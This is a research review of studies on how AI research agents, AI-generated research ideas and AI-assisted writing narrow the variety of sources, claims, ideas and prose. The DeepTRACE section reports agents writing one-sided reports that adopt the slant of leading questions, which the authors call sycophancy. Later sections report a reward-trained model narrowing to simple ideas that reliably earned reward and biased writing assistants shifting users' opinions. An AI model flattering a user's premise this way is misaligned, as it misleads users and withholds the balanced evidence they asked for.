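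Different engines have more of their most-cited websites in common than comparisons of individual pages suggest. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, collected 17,211 citations from ten Chinese and Western platforms. Each platform's top 20 domains received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. On average, two platforms' top-20 lists had about seven domains in common (an overlap score of 0.20). The Chinese and English platforms cited largely separate sets of sites, so two platforms in the same language probably share more than seven.

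### One agent, several runs

In Romanov and Niederer's test, the average overlap between two runs of the same agent was 0.31 for ChatGPT, 0.23 for Claude and 0.09 for Gemini. Pykälä and Kaski had found a median of only 0.01 for Google's agent, but they counted all web pages, while Romanov and Niederer asked specifically for research articles.

An agent that searches a fixed collection can be more stable. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025) tested a tool that writes literature reviews from the academic database Semantic Scholar. They asked it ten questions about the measurement of science, then repeated them four days later. Depending on the question, between 34.2% and 95.5% of the first report's references reappeared in the second (Jaccard overlaps of 0.24 and 0.78 for the two extreme questions). The most common venues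 hardly changed. *Scientometrics*, *PLoS ONE* and arXiv supplied 29% of the references in the first round and 31% in the second. A report may therefore keep drawing on the same parts of the literature even when the individual papers change.

In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) ran an agent ten times on each question. They measured variation in answers, findings and citations separately, because source lists can't show whether a report's content also changes. A language model split each report into findings (single factual claims) and grouped those that expressed the same fact. Citations counted as the same if their web addresses matched after minor clean-up.

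Each run was then represented by a vector with a 1 for every item it contained and a 0 for every item that appeared only in other runs. The variation is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors of each pair of runs. For answers, the variation is the share of pairs that give different answers. For citations, if two runs each cite ten pages and share four of them, their cosine similarity is 4/10, so the variation is 0.6.

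On 20 difficult questions with known answers, two runs gave different answers 62% of the time, a variation score of 0.62. Variation was 0.83 for findings and 0.62 for citations, so if their lists were equally long, two runs shared about 17% of their findings and 38% of their citations.

Zhai and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment with a search service designed to return the same results for the same query. They varied the randomness of each part of the agent in turn. Across these settings, variation averaged 0.76 for findings and 0.44 for citations, so an agent can take different claims from much the same pages. The size of the gap is uncertain because matching findings requires a judgment about meaning, while matching citations only requires comparing web addresses, and because a report contained about 90 findings but only six or seven citations.

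### Variation as a defect

Zhai and colleagues treat this variation as a reliability problem. They give the example of a patient who asks an agent three times whether a medication is safe and receives conflicting advice. To reduce the variation, they made the agent write its notes and reasoning in a fixed format. They also had it write several independent sets of search queries at the start and use only the queries that appeared in every set. If no query appeared in every set, the agent used the first set.

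| Version of the agent | Variation in answers | Variation in findings | Variation in citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 24% |
| Fixed format | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 36% |
| Shared queries only | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 32% |
| Both changes | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 36% |

Together, the changes lowered average variation from 0.69 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, a drop of about a third. Zhai and colleagues call this a 22% reduction, but 0.22 is the absolute difference between the two scores. Accuracy rose at the same time. On a question with a single right answer, two runs that disagree can't both be right, so much of the lost variation was presumably error.

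The same method could exclude relevant sources on an open question. Suppose an agent writes three sets of queries about the congestion charge. All three cover traffic and revenue, but only one covers people without a bus service. The agent drops that query and may never find any pages about them. If models from different companies tend to generate the same queries first, this filter would also make their agents more alike.

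The experiment doesn't show how large this effect would be. The 20 questions all had known answers, and the query filter alone hardly changed the variation in citations. Still, rewarding an agent for giving the same report every time pushes it toward uniformity, whatever the rubric contains.

### What retrieval adds to a model's claims

Counting claims measures the content of reports more directly than counting links. For each of their 155 topics, Wright and colleagues gave every model 200 differently worded requests, such as one for an essay on the topic. They extracted 70 million claims from the 1.7 million answers and counted two claims as the same only if each implied the other.

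Under this strict rule, "The charge reduced traffic by a fifth" and "The charge reduced traffic" count as different claims, because the first implies the second but not the reverse. The effective numbers are therefore high for every system, and comparing systems is more informative than the numbers themselves.

The most varied model, GPT-5, had an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic. The top 40 Google results had 3,110, about 19% more. The true gap is probably larger, because the web sample covered a smaller share of the claims available from search than the model samples covered of the claims the models could generate.

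Wright and colleagues also tested each model with retrieval, which means that a program adds relevant passages from web pages to the prompt. They estimated the average effective number for each set-up:

| Source of the claims | Effective number of claims |
|---|---|
| Model's memory | 940 |
| Model with retrieved passages | 1,596 |
| Google results | 3,111 |

Retrieval therefore closed about 30% of the gap between memory and search. The retrieved passages came from the top 20 results instead of the top 40, and each prompt had room for only a few of them. A research agent can run many searches and read whole pages, so it might close more of the gap. Or it might keep selecting the same claims from a larger pool. The study didn't test research agents, so it can't show which is more likely.

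The benefit of retrieval was also greater for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for topics about the other countries in the study. Across countries, this benefit correlated strongly (0.73) with the variety of claims in the search results. The researchers ran all the searches from the United States, which may have given them fewer local sources for some countries.

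Language is another possible source of narrowing. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of eight countries, the models reproduced a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles, and the local-language articles were not significantly ahead for any country. Similarly, agents that search only in English for evidence on an Italian city's congestion charge could all miss much of the Italian debate.

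### Reports that follow the question

An agent with access to varied sources can still present only one side of a debate. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 168 questions based on debates from the website ProCon. The wording favoured one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

GPT-5 labelled each statement in an answer as supporting, opposing or neutral toward the side that the question implied. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for each side. The table shows the results for research agents in August 2025. The second column is a rough calculation from the published averages, and the last is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported.

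| Research agent | One-sided answers | Relevant statements per report | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | about 124 | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | about 24 | 74.6% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | about 7 | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | about 3 | 53.6% |
| Copilot | 94.8% | about 5 | 90.2% |

The result for GPT-5 is the most striking, because a single opposing statement among more than a hundred would have avoided the label. The high rates for Gemini and Copilot are harder to interpret, because an answer with only three to five relevant statements can easily be one-sided, and such low counts are surprising for products that write long reports. The companies have released newer models since then, so the figures don't describe their current agents.

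The rates of one-sided answers don't show whether those answers took the user's side. But Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5's agent received opposite versions of a question and wrote a one-sided report for each. They see this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

Sycophancy could preserve some disagreement between reports. Suppose fifty analysts ask why a congestion charge would work and fifty ask why it would fail. If the agent always accepts the question's premise, the hundred reports split evenly, although each reader sees only one side. But if all hundred analysts copy the same leading question from their minister, their reports may all favour the same conclusion. The variety of conclusions then depends on how people word their questions. Comparing agents on identical prompts can't measure this effect.

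### Different links, same claims?

Two reports can have nearly identical content even if their source lists overlap little. If 200 web pages describe the same official evaluation of a congestion charge, and two agents each cite ten of them at random, the two lists will have an average of 0.5 pages in common. There is a 59% chance that they have none in common, even though all the evidence in both reports comes from the same evaluation.

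*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) provides some evidence that AI search engines can give similar answers while citing different sources. Across settings, the median similarity between answers to matched queries ranged from 0.70 to 0.81, while the cited domains overlapped little. However, the audit compared domains over whole collections of answers, not question by question, so it can't show that the similar answers cited different sources. The similarity scores are also weak evidence that the answers made the same claims, because the embeddings used to calculate them mostly measure topic.

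Inaccurate citations could also explain such a pattern. In *DeepTRACE*, the best agent's citations supported the statements they accompanied only 79% of the time. An agent may take a claim from its model's memory, or from a page it doesn't cite, and then attach a link to a page that is merely on the same subject. Two agents with similar models could then make the same claim with different links. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues didn't trace where unsupported statements came from, so this remains a possibility.

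Different links can therefore support the same claims, but none of these studies measures how often this happens in reports by different research agents. Zhai and colleagues' results show that similar links can also lead to different findings. Overlap between source lists is thus a poor substitute for comparing content.

A direct test would be to give several agents the same open questions and run each agent several times. Researchers would then group the claims in the reports by meaning and the cited pages by the original study or document behind them. If the agents cited different pages but relied on the same documents, more varied search results could make the reports less alike only if they led to different evidence. If the agents used different documents and still made the same claims, the cause would more likely be how they select and combine what they read, and changing search alone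 would do little.

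## Research ideas from AI agents compared with published papers

Unlike agents that write reports on existing evidence, agents that propose new research could go beyond what others have already written, and developers explicitly ask them for originality. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared 219,655 ideas from such agents with published papers in the same areas of science. Most of these agents also search the literature, as report-writing agents do, and some score their own drafts on a list of quality criteria.

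### How the agents produced their ideas

Tang and Yang grouped papers that cite the same earlier work, which gave them 155 research areas in 12 fields. They drew 11,520 sets of five related papers from these areas, all published between 2020 and 2025. Each agent received the titles and abstracts of one set, the seed papers, and had to propose one new idea.

An agent here consists of a language model and a framework, the program that organises the model's work. The zero-shot framework sends the model a single request. AI Scientist has the model criticise and revise its idea over five rounds, and Agent Laboratory simulates a conversation between a postdoc and a PhD student. ResearchAgent develops a problem, a method and an experiment, and scores drafts of each. Co-Scientist ranks competing hypotheses by novelty, significance, feasibility and testability. All five frameworks prompt the model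 for novelty, and Agent Laboratory's prompt requires an idea "unlike anything seen before".

Four of the five models were open, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, ran only on a small sample from 2022 because of its cost. One of the open models extracted the research question and method from each idea and paper to make them comparable, and the embeddings were calculated from these extracts.

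### Four measures

The first measure, breadth, is the average embedding distance between two ideas in the same research area. The second is an idea's distance from the average vector of its five seed papers. The third is the share of the top 10% of keywords in the field's papers from the following year that the ideas cover.

New ideas have no citations, so the fourth measure uses those of the 20 most similar human papers in the area. If paper *p* has $c_p$ citations, its score is

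$$s_p = \ln(1+c_p) - \text{average of } \ln(1+c) \text{ over other papers from the same area and year}$$

An idea's score is the average over its 20 neighbours. The human comparison group is the seed papers for breadth and, for the other measures, follow-on papers, which are later papers that cite at least one seed paper.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 |
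| Distance from seed papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Coverage of next year's frequent topics | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers. This held for every framework and model, and in every field except mathematics, where the AI ideas were very slightly more spread out. Even in mathematics, they stayed closer to the seeds and covered fewer of the next year's topics.

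Using different agents made the AI ideas more varied, but still less varied than the human papers. The average distance was 0.572 between ideas from different frameworks and 0.570 between ideas from different models. Changing the framework closed about 40% of the gap with human papers.

Other studies also found similar ideas across models. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to make models more creative and found that solutions from different providers' models remained alike and heavily favoured digital technology. Similarity scores alone are weak evidence of convergence, as Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out for answers to the same prompt. Tang and Yang's comparison includes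 human papers, which at least provide a baseline within the same research area.

### How solid is the breadth gap?

As a robustness check, Tang and Yang measured how far ideas lie from the centre of their area, meaning the average vector of all the ideas there. The result was 0.340 for AI ideas and 0.362 for human papers. However, this is nearly the same measure in another form. For a large set of vectors of length 1,

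$$\text{average distance from centre} \approx 1 - \sqrt{1 - \text{breadth}}$$

so the two breadth figures already imply about 0.33 and 0.37. Repeating the comparison with a different embedding model would have been a stronger test. The size of the gap also depends on how the data are combined. Weighted by the number of research areas, the separate results for the 12 fields give an average gap of about 0.031, or 5%.

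The seed papers might anchor the agents to a few topics. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, using 45,000 ideas on 15 machine learning topics. Ideas from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas that models produced without papers. But when the researchers pooled ideas from different sets of papers, four of the five methods of choosing papers gave 10.2% to 18.1% more variety than using no papers.

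Tang and Yang's breadth figures also pool ideas from many sets of five seed papers. Each area had 20 sets for every year it was sampled, so for the four open models, at most about one pair of ideas in twenty came from the same set. Anchoring to a particular set therefore can't explain much of their breadth gap. If the results from machine learning apply more widely, the variety of seed papers may even have made the gap smaller.

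Model size doesn't easily explain this either. GPT-5.4 was the most concentrated of the five models, with a breadth of 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the human papers in its sample. But that sample had only 2,400 runs. If every framework ran on each sampled set and the sets were spread evenly over the areas, each area had five sets, and about one in six pairs of ideas came from the same set of five papers. Such pairs tend to be more alike, so GPT-5.4 may look more concentrated than it would in the full experiment.

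A model's settings can also affect how varied its ideas are. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation Diversity* reports on more than 300,000 ideas from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the distance between ideas on the same keyword by 13% to 36%. The experiment started from keywords instead of papers, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with Tang and Yang's, but a gap of 7.5% is small enough that different settings might close it.

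### What the frameworks changed

| Framework | Breadth | Distance from seed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 |

ResearchAgent and Co-Scientist, which explicitly score or rank drafts on quality criteria, produced the most varied ideas. Selecting drafts by similar criteria therefore doesn't necessarily make the ideas less varied. This is only weak evidence about training on such criteria, because the frameworks used them only to choose between drafts and left the models unchanged.

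Agent Laboratory's ideas were the furthest from the seed papers but also the most alike. Its prompt, originally for machine-learning research, includes a question about which machine-learning models and data sets to use, and Tang and Yang used it in every field, including medicine and sociology. Such a prompt can make ideas less like the seed papers and more like each other. AI Scientist's prompt excludes projects that an academic laboratory couldn't afford. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from the prompts.

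### Distance, topics and citations

The distance gap is larger than the breadth gap, at 21%, but the comparison favours the human papers. An agent receives all five seeds as its starting point, while a follow-on paper only has to cite one of them, perhaps in passing. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the seeds are no more alike than other papers in their area, with an average similarity *s* of 0.401. Then

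$$\text{distance of a seed from the average of all five} \approx 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1+4s}{5}} = 0.28$$

$$\text{distance of another paper from the same area} \approx 1 - \frac{s}{\sqrt{(1+4s)/5}} = 0.44$$

The follow-on papers, at 0.410, are close to the figure for an arbitrary paper in the area. Some of their distance may reflect a weak connection to the seeds, not bold exploration. (The seeds are probably more alike than assumed, which would lower the first figure and raise the second.)

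A separate analysis of questions and methods is more informative about framing. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas had a research question that was absent from the seed papers, while 90.4% had a new method. In one example, all five frameworks received the same papers on capturing connections between distant points in a network, and they proposed five technical solutions to much the same problem: "PolyWalker", "GraphMamba", "PolyWalk-LR", "PolyDiff-GNN" and "AdaptiveWalk-GNN". However, Tang and Yang give no equivalent percentages for follow-on papers, and much human research also applies new methods to known questions.

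Coverage of next year's topics does not measure originality, since an agent that proposed only neglected topics would score zero even if every idea were excellent. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, came closest to the human papers, with coverage of 36.3% compared with their 39.1%. Coverage also grows with the number of ideas, which probably explains why it was only 7.3% for GPT-5.4's small sample and 14.2% for the corresponding human papers.

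The citation score is the weakest of the four measures. When Tang and Yang tested it on human papers, its correlation with the papers' own citation scores was only 0.155. The main results also compare estimates for AI ideas with actual citations for follow-on papers. Averaging over neighbours pulls estimates towards the local average, so an idea as good as a highly cited paper would tend to score lower than that paper. The overall AI score of 0.387 is also below the scores of all five frameworks, which range from 0.411 to 0.427, and this is hard to explain if all the scores cover the same areas.

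The score is defined so that the average paper in an area gets 0, so 0.387 is good even at face value. GPT-5.4's ideas scored 0.472, about the same as the human papers in its sample.

### A fairer human baseline

Published papers aren't a representative sample of researchers' ideas, because they include only those that researchers chose, obtained funding for, carried out and got past reviewers. This process could make the human papers look more varied, because researchers avoid repeating published work, while the agents couldn't see one another's proposals. It could also make them look less varied, because funders and reviewers may reject unusual ideas. Finished studies also describe particular materials, patients or data, which a proposal may leave open. Recent papers may also include ideas that came from AI.

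*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares human and model ideas with more closely matched starting points. For each published paper, the researchers reconstructed a small set of earlier works that could have led to it, then asked models for an idea based on the same works. They sorted the ideas by the kind of opportunity each identified and the kind of method it used. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range and were concentrated on combining existing work. This pattern held across model families and scientific fields. Because the models were given the same earlier works, unequal starting points are less likely to explain the whole difference. However, the human ideas had also been selected and carried out, which may explain part of it.

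A fairer test would give researchers and agents the same five papers, search engine access and proposal form. Researchers would work separately and submit every proposal, including poor ones. Experts who don't know who wrote each proposal could then judge which differences matter scientifically. The comparison should also include several proposals from the same researcher, because many ideas from one model are a poor match for papers by many different people.

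### When agents test their own ideas

Agents can narrow their search further when they move from proposing ideas to running experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work in parallel on how to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. When the agents chose their own directions, they quickly concentrated on a few approaches. The group stayed more varied, improved faster and achieved a better final result when each agent began with a different direction.

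All nine agents used Claude Opus 4.6, so the experiment doesn't show convergence between models. Because the agents also shared their findings and code, some may have copied a successful approach instead of arriving at it independently. Still, the agents got better results with assigned directions, which suggests that the lost variety had practical value.

Training on experimental results can have an even stronger effect. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model proposed changes to a small language model's training program and received a reward based on how well they worked. Two common ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals (40%) at the start of reinforcement learning and 119 of 128 (93%) near the end. The model had learned to repeat simple ideas that reliably earned a reward. This is direct evidence that a reward can narrow research ideas, although the reward came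 from running code, not from a rubric.

Narrowing can also happen within a single project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 worth of model use, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the authors clearly rejected both of the agents' finished papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

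The agents gave up on their hypotheses too quickly. They started with the most ambitious ones, tested them on small or artificial data sets and moved on to weaker ideas when the results were poor. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time writing a paper to argue that the problem had no solution of the requested kind. Neither agent started again, even though their own reviews kept recommending rejection.

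Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran weak experiments and reported a negative result. The evidence covers only two papers and five runs, and the authors who graded the work knew that AI had written it. The agents had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result. But if agents often abandon their boldest ideas after a weak test, their finished papers could be more alike than their proposals, and comparing only the proposals would not reveal this.

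## Essays and papers that people write with AI help

A person who writes with AI help decides what to ask for, what to keep and what to change. This could keep writing varied, because a hundred analysts who ask the same model about a congestion charge know different things and may reject different suggestions. Whether it does depends on how much of the model's output they accept. Researchers have studied this in essays, stories and scientific papers.

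### Early experiments with essays and stories

In one of the first experiments, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays with and without a language model. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026), different writers' essays were less varied when people wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. A base model had no significant effect, so post-training may affect the variety of assisted writing as well as of a model's own answers.

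Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested a lighter form of help. They had 293 people write short stories alone, with one idea from a model, or with up to five, and 600 people rated the results. Lee (2026) reports in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* that stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those written alone. Less creative writers gained more, about 10.7% in novelty.

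The assisted stories were also more alike than the unassisted ones. With one idea from the model, the increase in similarity equalled 10.7% of the range of scores among unassisted stories. Offering up to five ideas hardly reduced the increase, which was then 8.9%. The model supplied only ideas, so stories can become more alike even when people do the writing. Each writer still had a good reason to accept the help, because it improved their own story.

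Some of the similarity may remain after people stop using AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave 61 students creative tasks for a week, and about half used ChatGPT on the middle five days. On the last day, when everyone worked without ChatGPT, the ChatGPT group had lost nearly all its advantage in quality. A month later, all the students listed uses for a sponge without help. The average similarity among the former ChatGPT users' answers was 0.39, up from 0.35 at the start, while the other group's was 0.33, down from 0.36. However, the ChatGPT group had only 31 members, so three people with similar habits would affect 87 of its 465 pairs, or nearly a fifth.

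### What 19 studies add up to

Small experiments like these are more convincing when combined. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies in which people created something with AI. They found a small but statistically significant increase in how similar AI users' work was in meaning. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results, didn't explain the increase.

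Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, gives the size of the effect as *d* = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the probability that a random score from AI users is higher than a random score from the control group is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.334}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.59$$

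where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no effect, it would be 0.50. A reader could hardly notice this difference in two essays, but it might matter across thousands.

The effect was stronger in tasks that restricted what an idea could be about. A question about a congestion charge also restricts the range of sensible answers, which is a reason to expect reports to converge at least as much. But this is an extrapolation, because the combined studies concern creative work.

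According to PsyPost, de Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small but significant loss of variety outside the laboratory, in quasi-experiments, which compare groups or periods that researchers didn't assign at random. They interpret the overall result as a gradual reorganisation of creative variety rather than a loss of creativity.

### Does the content survive an edit?

Many people write a draft themselves and then ask a model to improve it. If the model changed only the wording, prose could become uniform while arguments stayed as varied as before. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence for roughly this view. The study covers more than 880,000 texts and appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

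One experiment used three models to polish or rephrase 1,000 scientific abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT. The variance in writing complexity between texts fell by 21% to 50% across collections and models. For example, it fell from 0.0091 to 0.0045 when Llama 3 rephrased the stories. There were exceptions, such as a 23% rise when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The core content apparently stayed the same, because 87% of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to their originals.

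No writer accepted or rejected these changes, so the percentages measure how models change texts, not what people publish. Sourati and colleagues followed published computer science abstracts, Reddit stories and local news articles from 2018 to 2023 or 2024. Variance dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release only in the news articles. It declined gradually after the release in the other two collections, and in the abstracts it had already been declining. Scimex's press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), describes a sharp drop in variability when ChatGPT appeared, which fits only the news articles.

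Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped predict later variance. It did for abstracts and stories, but not for news. The result for stories is fragile because the test fits about 40 coefficients to about 60 months of data. Even a reliable result couldn't rule out another cause, such as a change in who posts stories on Reddit.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about content. They used essays on self-driving cars that 86 students had drafted in 2021 and then revised in response to an expert's comments. They gave three newer models the same drafts and comments, with instructions that ranged from correcting grammar to expanding the essay. The models' revisions moved the essays further in embedding space and mostly in the same direction, while the students' revisions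 moved them a short way and in various directions.

Some edits changed the argument. One student listed several objections to self-driving cars before concluding that the benefits were greater. The model's version mentioned only that the technology was imperfect and called continued investment "the responsible course". Another student's draft ended with "perhaps America is not ready". A grammar edit removed "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently". Abdulhai and colleagues report a general shift in favour of the cars, but base this on a qualitative reading and examples, not on a count of essays that changed sides.

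They also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Fifty-five of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked, and the rest formed a control group. Of the 55, 27 had the model generate much of their text, while 28 used it lightly or not at all. A model classified the position each essay took, and neutral essays were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than in the control group. The light users' essays resembled the control group's.

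| | Polished texts (Sourati and colleagues) | Revised drafts (Abdulhai and colleagues) | New essays (Abdulhai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Finished abstracts and stories | First drafts with expert comments | A question |
| Who made the final changes | The model | The model | The participant |
| Test of content | Similarity of each text to its original | Size and direction of the change, compared with human revisions | Position on the question |
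| Result | Meaning largely the same | Large changes in a common direction | More neutral essays among heavy users |

The studies disagree partly because they give models different tasks. Polishing a finished abstract leaves less room for new content than expanding a draft or writing an essay from scratch. The studies also test content in different ways. If an essay switches from opposing a congestion charge to supporting it, its topic stays the same, so its embedding could remain very close to the original's.

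Even if embeddings measured meaning perfectly, both results could be true of the same edits. Suppose an edit adds the same component to the vector of every text, at right angles to all the originals. If each edited text has similarity *c* to its original, the distance between any two texts changes from *D* to

$$D_{\text{after}} = c^2 D_{\text{before}}$$

With *c* = 0.95, every text stays very close to its original, but the average distance between texts falls by about 10%. To detect this kind of convergence, one has to compare the edited texts with one another rather than each with its own original.

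Another result from Sourati and colleagues suggests that polishing a text also removes some signs of the speaker's politics. They trained classifiers to identify political speakers' parties from their original texts, then applied them to rewritten versions. Accuracy fell from 0.664 to 0.591, compared with 0.490 for random guessing, and the classifiers more often mistook Republicans for Democrats. The classifiers may rely on word choice, so this doesn't show that the speakers' arguments changed. But readers also use word choice to judge where an author stands.

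### How much people hand over

Heavy users may differ from the control group in other ways despite random assignment, because participants chose how much to use the model. People without a firm opinion about money may be more likely to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. A fairer comparison would include all 55 participants who had access to the model. If the light users among them wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, the increase would be about 34%, half the published figure.

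The same trial suggests why studies that average over all users may find only small effects. Suppose each analyst would normally choose one of ten framings of the congestion charge at random, and a share *a* of them adopt the model's framing instead, which is one of the ten. The probability that two analysts use the same framing is

$$P = 0.1 + 0.9\,a^2$$

because two analysts are more likely to agree only if both have adopted the model's framing. If 49% adopt it, which is the share of heavy users in the trial, the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.32. At 75% it is 0.61, and at 100% it is 1. A modest effect while half the writers rely on a model is therefore compatible with a much larger one when nearly all of them do.

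Writers don't have to hand over the whole text to adopt a model's position. In an experiment that Kosch and colleagues describe, Jakesch and colleagues gave 1,506 people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate. It influenced both what the participants wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. 刘 (2026), in *AI与人*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes related work in which biased suggestions still affected people's opinions weeks later. In another experiment in the same article, automatic completions made Indian participants' wording more American. Editing can't restore an argument that the writer no longer wants to make. (Whether developers can build assistants that preserve variety is a separate matter.)

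The assistants in these experiments were deliberately biased or offered completions that users hadn't requested, so a research agent might influence its users less. It might also influence them more, because a long report with citations looks like the result of an investigation rather than a suggestion. In either case, the experiments show that a person's approval of a text is weak evidence that they held its position before using the assistant.

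### Scientists who use AI

Scientific papers are more like analysts' reports than stories are, and databases hold millions written before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), accepted by *Nature*, is the largest study of AI and the range of topics scientists study. It covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, published between 1980 and 2025. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations.

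As a group, though, the papers that used AI were less varied. Hao and colleagues converted papers into vectors, drew samples from each group and measured the "diameter" of the space each sample covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another.

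In this study, "AI" covers language models but also older methods, including support vector machines, which classify data and long predate chatbots, and the neural networks that dominated from 2015 to 2022. The results for the period since 2023 are preliminary. A program identified AI papers from their titles and abstracts, so a geologist who had ChatGPT draft a paper on conventional fieldwork would probably count as a non-user. The study is about AI as a research method, so it contains little evidence about its use as a writing aid.

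It is hard to separate AI's effect from the choices of its users here. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and found that those who used AI still published more and had more citations. But their best explanation for the narrower range of topics is that AI suits questions with plenty of data, and scientists who already worked on such questions had more reason to adopt it. Papers that share a method also tend to share vocabulary, which could bring their vectors closer together even if they address different problems. The researchers say they can't fully establish cause and effect. The 4.63% is a difference between two groups, and AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole narrowed by that much.

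刘's article, which draws on a September 2026 *Nature* report, describes a study of language models and science that covers more than 400,000 papers in Web of Science, a large database of journals. After ChatGPT's release, each author published more papers, and the papers became more alike in both content and language. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of using AI from the effects of other changes in the same years, such as new fashions in research topics. Interest in AI grew quickly after 2022 and could have made papers more alike even if nobody had used a chatbot to write them.

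Comparing groups of authors over the same years is more informative. In *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025), researchers who adopted GPT began to write more like the model after ChatGPT's release, while other researchers' style changed less. Junior scholars who used it began to write more like senior ones. A general change of fashion should have affected both adopters and non-adopters. However, the adopters chose to use GPT, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison is also convincing only if the method of identifying adopters doesn't depend on their style.

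*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found that papers from other countries became more similar to American ones after ChatGPT's release, after accounting for differences between fields, journals and years. The change was small, ranging from 0.2% in the social sciences to 0.5% in engineering. There was no such trend before the release, so a slow, long-running drift towards American English is an unlikely explanation. However, the similarity measure reflects topics as well as language.

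Even writers who never use AI may not be a clean comparison group. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted speech. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, a short conversation with a chatbot led participants to adopt its words. AI's vocabulary can therefore spread to people who write without it. If this happens, comparing users with non-users underestimates AI's influence, and counting words typical of AI overestimates how many texts a model has drafted.

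Field evidence on the sources that authors use is mixed. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed three large collections of preprints for the journal *Science* and found that researchers who used language models produced more manuscripts and discovered more diverse earlier work. AI search may have led them to work they would otherwise have missed. Yan and Ni found no broader use of knowledge from different fields after 2023 in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*. The two results may be compatible, since a biologist can find less familiar papers without leaving biology.

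### Forty-four years of one conference

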